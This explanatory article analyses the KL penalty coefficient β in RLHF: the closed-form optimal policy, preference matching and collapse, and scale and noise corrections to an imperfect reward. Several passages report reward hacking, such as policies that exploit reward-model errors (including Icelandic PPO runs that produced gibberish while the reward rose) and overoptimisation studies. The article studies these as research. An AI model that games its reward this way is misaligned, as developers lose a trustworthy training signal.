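# The KL penalty coefficient in RLHF when the reward model is imperfect

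## The KL penalty, the learned reward and the probabilities they imply

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The score only estimates what people prefer, and hard enough training will exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from a fixed earlier version of itself. The KL penalty coefficient, β, is the weight on that penalty.

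Researchers disagree about what β does when the reward model's score is wrong. Some think it distorts people's preferences, while others think it corrects a score that is on the wrong scale. Still others think it protects against the score's mistakes, or is little more than a way of stopping training early. All of these views can start from the same formula for the model that perfect training would produce.

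### From comparisons to a reward

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the pipeline with the prompt "Please suggest a drink" and two possible answers, coffee and tea. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a general pretrained model further on good example answers. The result usually serves as the reference model, the fixed version from which the penalty measures distance.

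In the second step, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to each prompt, human labelers say which they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in the early work) makes answers that score better than expected more likely and the others less likely.

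The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer to a prompt a single number, its reward r, and makes the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 the logistic function of the reward margin, r₁ − r₂:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

When the margin is zero, people are equally likely to choose either answer. Solving the formula for the margin gives the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who choose answer 1. Developers choose the reward model's parameters to make the labelers' recorded choices most probable under this formula.

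So the reward has a unit. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe their reward model as a predictor of log-odds, and they read its output that way. Summaries that they had filtered out of their dataset scored more than 0.5 worse on average, which they translate as about 1.6 times less likely to win a comparison. (Strictly, it is the odds that change by that factor.)

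The true reward is the score that would reproduce people's preference rates exactly, and the learned reward is the reward model's estimate of it. This definition of the true reward assumes that such a score exists. If each answer has a single score, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another must add up along a chain. For example, if the log-odds are 0.8 for preferring coffee to tea and 0.5 for preferring tea to water, they must be 1.3 for preferring coffee to water. People's preferences may not add up this way, and where they don't, no single score per answer can reproduce them exactly.

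### The objective

Write ρ(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y to some prompt, and π(y) for the same probability in the model under training. RLHF seeks the π that maximises

expected reward under π − β · KL(π‖ρ)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/ρ(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical distributions and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

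The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Here the average is over the trained model's own answers, which Lambert calls the reverse KL in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It penalizes giving answers that are very rare in the reference model much more than dropping answers that are common there. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between coffee and tea. A model that always answers coffee has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, the maximum for a model that gives only those two answers. If a model instead spends half its time on a string of random characters with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, and splits the rest evenly between coffee and tea, the divergence is about 6.2 nats.

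Training code samples an answer from the current model instead of summing over every possible answer. For each token in the sample, it subtracts the log-probability under the reference model from the log-probability under the current model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the penalty is applied at each token and the reward is given once, at the end. The token differences add up to the difference for the whole answer, so the theory can treat an answer as a single unit.

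When β is zero, the policy that maximizes the objective always gives the highest-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues point out that this happens even when the preference for that answer is only 51 to 49.

### The optimal policy

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the distribution from which a model draws its answers. For any β above zero, the best policy has a closed form, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) states. The derivation below follows Lambert.

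Divide the objective by −β. This turns the maximum into a minimum and leaves its location alone. The quantity to minimise is then the average, over answers drawn from π, of

log(π(y)/ρ(y)) − r(y)/β

Next, build a new distribution q. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

q(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

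Taking logarithms gives log ρ(y) + r(y)/β = log q(y) + log Z. Put that into the quantity to minimise and it becomes

KL(π‖q) − log Z

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the minimum is at π = q. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), and the results rescaled so they sum to 1.

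Z is hopeless to compute, since it covers every answer the model could possibly write. Fortunately comparisons between answers don't need it. For two answers to the same prompt, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the term cancels out of the reward margin, and it cancels from the ratio of the two optimal probabilities in the same way:

q₁/q₂ = (ρ₁/ρ₂) · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

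The logarithm of that line is the identity on which most of the argument about β turns:

log-odds of the trained model = log-odds of the reference model + margin/β

The log-odds here are those of the implied preference probability, which is the probability a model assigns to one answer divided by the total it assigns to that answer and a second answer. If training has reached the optimum, the identity holds for any pair of answers, however many others the model might give.

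Calculus on a two-answer case gives the same result and shows how β weighs reward against divergence from the reference model. Suppose the model says coffee with probability p. Raising p increases the expected reward at a rate equal to the margin. It also increases the penalty, at a rate of β times the gap between the model's log-odds and the reference model's. At the optimum the two rates are equal, so the log-odds have moved by margin/β, and halving β doubles that shift.

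### Coffee against tea

Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea. The true margin is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. Suppose also that the reward model has learned exactly this margin, and that the reference model gives the two drinks equal probability, so its log-odds are zero. The trained model's log-odds are then 0.847/β.

| β | Margin/β | Odds of coffee to tea | Probability of coffee | KL from the reference model (nats) |
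|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 5.4 to 1 | 0.845 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 8.47 | about 4,800 to 1 | 0.9998 | 0.69 |

The reward model is perfect in every row, but only β = 1 reproduces the 70/30 split, which Xiao and colleagues call preference matching. A higher β keeps the trained model too close to the reference model's even split, and a lower β exaggerates the majority preference.

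The last column shows a divergence of only 0.69 nats at β = 0.1, even though the model almost never gives the drink that three in ten people prefer as its answer. A small KL divergence is therefore poor evidence that the model still produces minority answers.

Suppose instead that the reference model is uneven and says coffee only 20% of the time, which is log-odds of −1.39. At β = 1 the trained model then says coffee with probability 0.37, so the drink most people prefer is still the less likely answer. At β = 0.5 the probability rises to 0.58, because changing β rescales only the reward's contribution to the log-odds and not the reference model's.

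### Why a value of β means nothing alone

Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the margins between responses. It doesn't change the optimal policy either, because Z absorbs the constant. Nor can the constant be inferred from the labelers' choices, since the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on margins. Developers therefore set it for convenience. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their rewards so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

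Multiplying every reward and β by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the policy depends on them only through the ratio reward/β. A reward model that doubles every margin therefore has the same optimal policy at β = 2 as an accurate one has at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues use this in their experiments, folding β into the reward and setting the penalty coefficient to 1.

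This second invariance does not hold for the Bradley-Terry formula. Doubling the margin for coffee to 1.69 implies that 84.5% of people prefer it, which is false. The scale of a learned reward therefore implies preference rates that can be right or wrong, and β changes that scale. Readers cannot tell from "β was 0.05" how strongly a model favours one answer over another unless they also know the reward's scale.

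*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that the best β changed with the reward model. Performance dropped sharply at low β with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and held up better with a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes this to larger reward models being harder to overoptimise, meaning that true quality is slower to fall as training pushes the learned score up. That may well be right, but the best β would also differ if the two reward models scored on different scales, and a sweep over β can't separate the two explanations without a check on the scales.

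Papers don't all use β for the same quantity. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes β as a temperature that controls the strength of the reward signal. Some papers instead follow the physics convention, in which β is the inverse of temperature. There, β is a weight on the reward, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. A formula with exp(r/β) uses β as a temperature, and one with exp(βr) uses it as the inverse. Papers also commonly use other letters for the penalty coefficient, which doesn't change its meaning. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) writes η, and Lambert uses λ in some formulas and β in others.

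### Where the early values came from

The KL penalty is older than RLHF on language models. Ziegler and colleagues took it from work by Jaques and colleagues on sequence models and dialogue. They used it to keep the model's answers varied and to keep the model within the range where the reward model is valid. In their story-continuation tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

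Their β was 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. For the continuation tasks they adjusted β during training, because runs with the same β and different random seeds had sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference model. A controller raised β when the divergence was above a target (6 or 10 nats, depending on the task) and lowered it when the divergence was below. They also rescaled the learned reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's answers, so their β is in standard deviations of reward per nat. Converting it to log-odds would require the standard deviation before rescaling.

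Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05, and Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02. Both teams shifted the reward to set its average but didn't rescale it, so differences in reward are still log-odds and the coffee example applies directly. At the exact optimum with β = 0.05, the 0.847 margin becomes 16.9, which is odds of about 23 million to 1. With β = 0.02, the odds exceed 10^18 to 1. The actual runs stopped after 1 million and 256,000 episodes respectively (one sampled answer each) and may have ended well short of the optimum.

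Nobody seems to have chosen these numbers with preference probabilities in mind. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), from the same line of work, says its coefficient, 0.02 in most runs, was picked "in an ad-hoc way" to keep the divergence in a range that looked reasonable. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) reports a coefficient of 0.04, with a reward normalised by its running mean.

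Small fixed values remain common. In his lecture slides *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert cites a default of 0.05 in the open-instruct training code. He also notes that the penalty is disappearing from recipes for models that use tools, and that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, were trained without it. Rewards in that kind of training often come from a program that checks the answer, which is much harder to exploit than a learned reward.

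### How a learned reward can be wrong

The simplest fault is a scale error, where every margin is too large or too small by the same factor. A reward model with this fault ranks all answers correctly but implies the wrong proportion of people who prefer each one. Developers can introduce it deliberately. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to variance 1, after which its margins could match the log-odds only by chance. Only reward/β matters, so changing β can fully correct a pure scale error, which is not true of any other fault on this list.

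Random noise raises some margins and lowers others. Much of it comes from limited data. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison, and their labelers agreed with one another only 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Training also adds noise. The order of the data and the starting weights affected the result, so the team trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best.

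Labelers can disagree and all be accurate. If 30% of people prefer tea to coffee, then 30% of accurate labels should be for tea, and the true reward encodes that split. The noise comes from estimating the reward from a limited number of labels. Ten labels might easily split 8 to 2 for coffee rather than 7 to 3, and the reward margin that fits them is then 1.39 instead of 0.847.

Systematic error favours some feature of an answer regardless of its quality. Length is the standard example, and Stiennon and colleagues measured the bias towards it in summaries. They had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked how often their larger reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so for 82.8% of all edits, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred the edit. For edits that also shortened the summary, the reward model's rate fell to 62.6%,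 against 76.4% for people, which showed a clear bias towards longer text that the overall rate had hidden.

A related problem comes from the labels, not the reward model. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained purely by reinforcement learning mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred them to human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model that learns this habit estimates the labelers' preferences correctly but doesn't capture the researchers' idea of a good summary. Under the definition of true reward used here, that mismatch doesn't count as reward error.

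The last fault appears when answers stop resembling the reward model's training data. That data comes largely from the reference model or similar models, so the reward model is extrapolating when it scores very different text. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports that in early PPO runs the language model learned to produce empty lines, random characters and unfinished words, while both the learned reward and the KL divergence rose sharply.

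The Icelandic project responded by rescaling the reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the start of training. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the optimal policy, but dividing by a standard deviation s changes it exactly as multiplying β by s would. If the raw scores had a standard deviation above 1, rescaling therefore had the same effect on the optimum as a stronger KL penalty. Training became stable, though slow, and rescaling may also have steadied PPO in ways that the formula doesn't cover.

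## The view that the coefficient distorts preferences

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF would produce a biased model even if the reward model had none of these faults and its margins exactly equalled the log-odds of people's preferences. They say the policy that maximises the objective almost never gives answers in the proportions in which people prefer them, and they blame the KL penalty. Their paper has since appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to the University of Pennsylvania's biostatistics department.

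Their standard is preference matching. With more than two answers they use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. A policy matches preferences if

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

where the sum runs over all answers y′ to the prompt. The ratio of any two probabilities is then exp(r₁ − r₂), which is also the odds that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2.

### Deriving a penalty that matches preferences

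Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an unknown function R of an answer's own probability, and work out which R would lead to a matching policy. They assume that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. The problem is then to maximise

Σ πᵢ · (rᵢ + R(πᵢ))

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, the first-order condition for each answer is

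rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ · R′(πᵢ) + λ = 0

Under a matching policy, rᵢ equals log πᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant

R has to work whatever the rewards are, so this must hold for every probability between 0 and 1. Differentiating removes the constant:

π · R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The first two terms are together the second derivative of π · R(π). Integrating twice and dividing by π gives the solution:

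R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant affects the optimum, because the terms containing them add the same amount to the objective for every policy. This holds for C₂/π because its average under π is C₂ times the number of answers. The remaining term, −log π, has an average under π equal to the Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are. The matching objective is therefore expected reward plus entropy, with the entropy given a weight of exactly one.

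The entropy bonus has a weight of one because reward margins are already in log-odds, and any other weight would rescale them, as β does. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses the same bonus, but developers can tune its weight for performance.

The KL penalty contributes −β · log π(y) + β · log ρ(y) for each answer. It fails the condition because the weight on log π is β rather than one, and because β · log ρ(y) varies between answers. Xiao and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for regularisers that vary between answers, but C₁ must still be the same for every answer. The exception they note is β = 1 with a reference model that gives every possible answer the same probability, which no language model does.

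The result depends on the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula. Xiao and colleagues also offer a regulariser for preference models that replace the exponential with some other increasing function g, but their 2024 proof relies on a step that holds only for the exponential. For example, if g(r) = r and two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, matching the preferences would mean a 2-to-1 split, but the policy that maximises their objective gives the first answer every time.

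### Bias from the reference model and bias from β

When the reward is exact, the log-odds identity for two answers becomes

trained odds = reference odds × (human odds)^(1/β)

Setting β to 1 leaves only the bias from the reference model. In the earlier example, a reference model that said coffee 20% of the time led to a trained model that said it 37% of the time. If the reference model had said it 1% of the time, the trained model would say it 2.3% of the time. A better reward model would not help, since the reward is already perfect.

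Xiao and colleagues found that very uneven reference probabilities are common. They generated two answers to each prompt in their dataset and computed the preference probability implied by the reference model, using two open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Most values were close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length causes this. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if a typical token has probability 0.5, ten extra tokens make a text 1,024 times less likely, a log-odds difference of 6.9. This is about eight times the margin between coffee and tea.

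When the reference model gives the responses equal probability, only the bias from β remains. The table gives the smallest majority for which the optimal policy chooses the majority's preferred response 99% of the time.

| β | Smallest majority that becomes 99% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 56% |
| 0.02 | 52% |

Xiao and colleagues say that at β = 0.1 a preference above 70% becomes more than 99%. This holds for any preference above about 61%. The last two rows use the values from Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, though their runs may not have come near the optimum.

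Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of either bias preference collapse. In theory the collapse is never complete, because the best policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to every answer the reference model can give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the loss of all but a few kinds of output. But the probability can be very small, as it is for tea, which gets about one answer in 4,800 at β = 0.1.

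The two biases can also cancel. With the reference model that says coffee 20% of the time, β = 0.38 gives the 70% that people want. But where the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the same β turns a 70% preference into 90%. Developers therefore can't fix the problem by searching for a single right β, because each pair of answers would need its own.

### Changing the measure of distance

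One might hope to escape the bias by measuring distance from the reference model differently. The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, each of which averages some convex function f of the ratio π(y)/ρ(y) over the reference model's answers. The optimal policy for any smooth member of the family, as long as every answer keeps some probability, has the form

π(y) = ρ(y) · g((r(y) − λ)/β)

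where g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The formula that Xiao and colleagues print leaves out λ, which cancels only for the KL divergence, but their conclusion survives.) The reference probability still multiplies everything, so an uneven reference model still biases the result. And g is an exponential only for the KL divergence in the direction RLHF normally uses. The others miss the human proportions even at β = 1 with an even reference model.

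The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. With this penalty, an even reference model and β = 1, the optimal policy says coffee 68% of the time, slightly below the correct 70%. If the reference model says coffee 20% of the time, the optimal policy at the same β says it 40% of the time. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, the policy says coffee 94% of the time. This is less extreme than the 99.98% under the usual penalty, but the other drink still gets under 6%, although 30% of people prefer it.

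GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the KL penalty jointly define a target distribution. With a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, that target tends to be concentrated in either direction. They therefore dispute the common belief that the usual direction is "mode seeking", meaning that it settles on one kind of answer, while the forward direction is "mass covering", meaning that it keeps them all.

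Suppose a maths problem has two correct solutions, the reference model gives one of them nine times as often as the other, and a program that checks answers gives both the same reward. The reward margin is zero, so by the formula the optimal policy keeps the nine-to-one ratio at every value of β. A forward KL penalty also preserves this ratio. Training makes the model correct more often but doesn't make the two solutions equally likely, whereas preference matching would.

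When rewards differ, a low β rarely allows a balanced mix of answers. Moving an answer from 1% to 99% of a pair takes a change of 9.2 in log-odds, which requires a reward change of 9.2 at β = 1 but only 0.46 at β = 0.05. Two good answers therefore both remain common only if the difference between their rewards is very close to the value that makes them equally likely. More exploration or longer training won't help, since both bring the model closer to the same concentrated target.

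The paper's title is stronger than this arithmetic supports, though. When correct answers have equal rewards, the objective leaves their mix exactly as varied as it was in the reference model, which is a problem only if that mix was already lopsided. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called MARA, which changes the target distribution so that it has several peaks.

### Splitting the penalty

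Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, also blame the KL penalty for a loss of variety. Their slides show three replies to a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member, and all three feature a Dr. Amelia with an elderly or ailing relative. The slides also cite earlier studies in which models given only supervised fine-tuning did not lose variety this way, which points to the preference-training stage.

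Their explanation is that the penalty does two jobs with one weight. Writing out the KL divergence gives

−β · KL(π‖ρ) = β · (entropy of π) + β · Σ π(y) · log ρ(y)

The entropy term rewards variety, and the other term rewards answers that the reference model finds likely. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the two terms separate weights. Call the weight on entropy a and the weight on the reference term b. The log-odds of the optimal policy are then

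(b/a) × log-odds of the reference model + margin/a

Setting a and b both to β recovers ordinary RLHF, and a = 1 with b = 0 gives the preference matching objective. With a single weight, developers who want the reward to overcome an uneven reference model have to lower β, which also reduces the entropy bonus that preserves minority answers. With separate weights, they can hold a at 1 and reduce only b. At b = 0.5, the policy trained from the 20% reference model answers coffee 54% of the time, compared with 37% under ordinary RLHF at β = 1.

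Lowering b too far is a problem because raising the reference probabilities to the power b/a flattens them, much as sampling at a high temperature does, and a language model at a very high temperature writes nonsense. For a above b, the optimal policy is the ordinary RLHF optimum at β = b with a temperature of a/b applied to whole answers. Standard temperature scaling flattens the distribution one token at a time, without accounting for the tokens that follow. This may be why Slocum and colleagues found their method similar to temperature scaling but better. They also report higher accuracy on hard problems when the model gets repeated attempts, and a wider range of social viewpoints.

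*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to the maximisation of expected reward, which the KL penalty "merely opposes", rather than to the penalty itself. The formula supports this explanation for the bias from β. A model that says coffee 99.98% of the time has too little penalty, and raising β would make it say tea more often. The formula doesn't support the explanation for the bias from the reference model, which exists only because of the penalty and gets worse as β rises. The claim that KL regularisation makes models overweight the majority therefore conflates the effect of a low β with the bias from the reference model, although the two call for opposite changes to β.

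### Whether matching is the right aim

Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. If 90% of labelers prefer the right answer to a sum and 10% prefer a wrong one, a matching policy gets the sum wrong one time in ten. A low β is much better for such prompts. But developers usually set one β for a whole training run, and a value that represents tea drinkers in proportion to their numbers also makes the policy reproduce labelers' arithmetic mistakes.

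Matching the proportions of users' preferences can lower average satisfaction, even in matters of taste. Suppose 70% of users always want coffee and 30% always want tea. A collapsed model that always suggests coffee satisfies 70% of them. A model that matches the proportions satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, because it often suggests tea to coffee drinkers. Someone who cares only about average satisfaction should prefer the collapsed model.

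The case for matching has to rest on something other than the average user, and Xiao and colleagues appeal to fair and informed decisions. If a city used a model to summarize what its residents wanted, leaving a 30% minority out of every draft would be a serious fault. This argument is strong when people read the model's answers as a summary of public opinion, but weak when each user just wants a good drink. A model that knew the user's tastes would do better than either policy.

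### Opinions and the texts that express them

The coffee example treats each drink as a single answer, but a language model produces texts, and many texts can express the same opinion. Suppose there are 10 ways to recommend coffee and 100 ways to recommend tea, and that every coffee text has a reward 0.847 higher than every tea text. The matching policy gives each coffee text 2.33 times the probability of each tea text. Coffee's total share is then 23.3 out of 123.3, or 19%. The policy's probabilities match human preferences for every pair of texts, but it still recommends tea 81% of the time, even though most people prefer coffee.

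The reference model can correct this. If it recommends coffee half the time in total, the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 gives coffee 70%, however many wordings share that half, because the probabilities of the wordings add up within each drink. So the reference term that Xiao and colleagues treat as a source of bias can also keep an answer from gaining probability just because it has more wordings. This also makes their finding about Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B less alarming than it looks, since one long sentence can be far less likely than another without the opinion it expresses being rare.

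Nonsense makes the counting problem much worse. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens. Even if 10^18 of them made sense, a matching policy would mostly produce gibberish unless gibberish scored about 175 points lower than sensible text. A gap of 5 points already implies that people choose the better text more than 99% of the time, so even an exact reward model might well not score gibberish low enough to prevent this.

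Something like this happened when Xiao and colleagues trained with the plain matching regulariser. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, was 2,343.56, against about 7 with the usual KL penalty. Llama-2-7B did better, at 7.15 against 5.48, although one of its outputs repeated the word "thank" over and over. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this happens because there are so many meaningless texts and because reward models generalise badly to them.

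Conditional preference matching sets a threshold, α, on the probability that the reference model assigns to a text. Texts above the threshold get the entropy bonus, and texts below it get the ordinary KL penalty with a weight of one. The optimal policy then provably matches preferences among the texts above the threshold, whatever α is. At α = 1, the method is practically the same as ordinary RLHF.

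They tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which are puzzling if they apply to whole answers. At most ten answers to a prompt can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and an answer of 200 tokens would hardly ever be among them. The method would then be almost identical to ordinary RLHF, but the results differ a good deal, so the experiments probably used a per-token threshold. In that case, the optimal policy's probability for each answer is still multiplied by the reference probabilities of its rarer tokens, so some of the reference model's bias remains. The theorem also no longer guarantees matching between two answers that both look natural.

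The conditional method brought the trained models' preferences between pairs of answers closer to the reward model's, but made the models less fluent. With β = 1, perplexity on Llama-2-7B rose from 4.82 under ordinary RLHF to 5.64 at α = 0.3 and 10.73 at α = 0.1. Surprisingly, the conditional method also had lower entropy than ordinary RLHF at the same β in all 18 combinations of model, β and α, although its derivation starts from an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method may concentrate on responses above the threshold, which would make its output less varied.

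All of these arguments assume that the reward is exact. Xiao and colleagues concede in an appendix that learned rewards are often inexact, and that β may then help recalibrate them.

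## The view that the coefficient corrects the scale of a faulty reward

Xiao and colleagues come close to reversing their verdict on β in the appendix that allows for inexact rewards. They write that reward models typically overfit their comparison data, which makes the learned reward inaccurate. Since only the ratio reward/β matters, β can serve as a "calibration parameter" that brings the learned reward closer to the true one. They conclude that if reward/β approximates the true reward well, the effect of β is "relatively minor".

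The appendix doesn't say when dividing by β would improve the reward, but the formula for the optimal policy supplies a condition.

### When dividing by β repairs the reward

Suppose that

learned reward = c × true reward + k

where k can differ from prompt to prompt but c is the same everywhere. The constant k cancels from every margin, so each learned margin is c times the true one. The log-odds identity then becomes

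log-odds of the trained model = log-odds of the reference model + (c/β) × human log-odds

Setting β = c leaves the human log-odds unchanged, and the only remaining distortion comes from the reference model. The rule that β = 1 matches preferences is a special case that holds when the reward is accurate, because then c = 1.

When 70% of people prefer coffee, the correct reward margin is 0.847. A reward model whose margins are four times too large gives 3.39, which implies that 96.7% prefer coffee. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model says coffee 96.7% of the time with β = 1 and 70% of the time with β = 4. The table gives the trained model's probability of saying coffee for three scale factors.

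| Scale factor c | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (margins too small) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 1 (accurate) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 4 (margins too large) | over 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

If the reference model outputs "coffee" only 20% of the time, the inflated reward with β = 4 raises that to 37%, the same as an accurate reward with β = 1.

The constant k doesn't affect the optimal policy, but it matters when someone compares scores across prompts. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models gave higher scores to answers that users had received well than to those received badly, across 948 different conversations. Conventional models trained on pairs did much worse than one trained on users' reactions. This makes it hard to set a single cut-off score for bad answers with the conventional models.

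### Measuring the scale factor

Estimating c takes human choices on pairs that the reward model never saw in training. The method is a logistic regression with no intercept:

log-odds that people choose answer 1 = a × learned margin

The true margin is the learned margin divided by c, so the slope a is 1/c, and setting β to 1/a restores the human log-odds. A slope of 0.25 means the learned margins are four times too large. One choice per pair is enough because the regression pools pairs with similar margins.

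The regression needs no intercept because the order of the two answers is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses both the margin and the outcome. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, includes every comparison in both orders when it measures calibration, and an intercept fitted to such data would be zero.

Engineers do the same thing to classifiers under the name of temperature scaling. They divide the classifier's raw scores by a temperature T, chosen so that its stated probabilities fit held-out labels. For a reward model, T is the estimate of c. *Safety-Flag* (2026) applied the method to general-purpose language models used as content moderators. The best temperatures ran from 2.7 to 9.0, so every model was overconfident. A single temperature cut the expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. (This error, ECE for short, is the average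 gap between predicted and observed frequencies, after sorting predictions into bins.)

Rescaling a moderator's scores does not change their order, so it does not change the moderator's decisions. RLHF also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still produce a badly skewed language model.

Older work on learning rewards could treat scale as a nuisance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) fitted a scaling factor by tenfold cross-validation on 1,812 human preferences, so that the units of reward would not affect its comparison of two theories of how people choose. It noted that multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't change which policies are optimal. This holds for plain reward maximisation, but rescaling the reward can change the optimal policy when the objective includes a KL penalty with a fixed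 weight.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, knowingly introduced a scale error. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. They always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference produced identical data. After the experiments, they rescaled the proxies' scores to fit the gold model's actual probabilities. They thought rescaling earlier would hardly have affected training, because their optimiser, Adam, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. Rescaling would also have moved the optimum only in runs with a positive β, and most of their runs had β = 0.

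### Random errors also call for a larger β

Random errors in a reward model's margins can make a larger β necessary even when the margins are right on average. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the expected gold reward at a given proxy score when the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. The same reasoning applies to margins.

Let the true margin m be normally distributed with mean zero and variance V. Let the learned margin be m plus an independent normal error with mean zero and variance N. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of m given the learned margin is, up to a constant,

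−m²/(2V) − (learned margin − m)²/(2N)

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

best estimate of m = learned margin × V/(V + N)

The distribution is normal, so its peak is also its mean. The estimate shrinks because a large learned margin is more likely than a small one to contain an error that enlarged it.

Because the RLHF objective is linear in the reward, a developer who is unsure of the true reward can put its expected value in the objective and get the policy that does best on average. Multiplying the reward by V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the true margins and N is the variance of the errors, has the same effect as multiplying β by 1 + N/V. β should therefore double if the two variances are equal, and be five times as large if the error variance is four times the true variance.

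When the learned margin is c times the true one plus noise, the same steps give β = c + N/(cV). A regression on human choices accounts for both the scale and the noise without estimating them separately. It gives a slightly larger β than the formula, about 2.2 instead of 2 when c, V and N are all 1, because the remaining uncertainty about each margin pulls average choice rates towards 50%.

Shrinkage is a weaker repair than correcting a scale error because it is right only on average. Suppose V and N are equal, the reference model is even, and the trained model should output "coffee" 70% of the time. At β = 2, it does so 72% of the time if the reward model overestimates the margin for coffee by 1, and 48% of the time if the reward model underestimates it by 1. No one can tell from the learned margin which error occurred.

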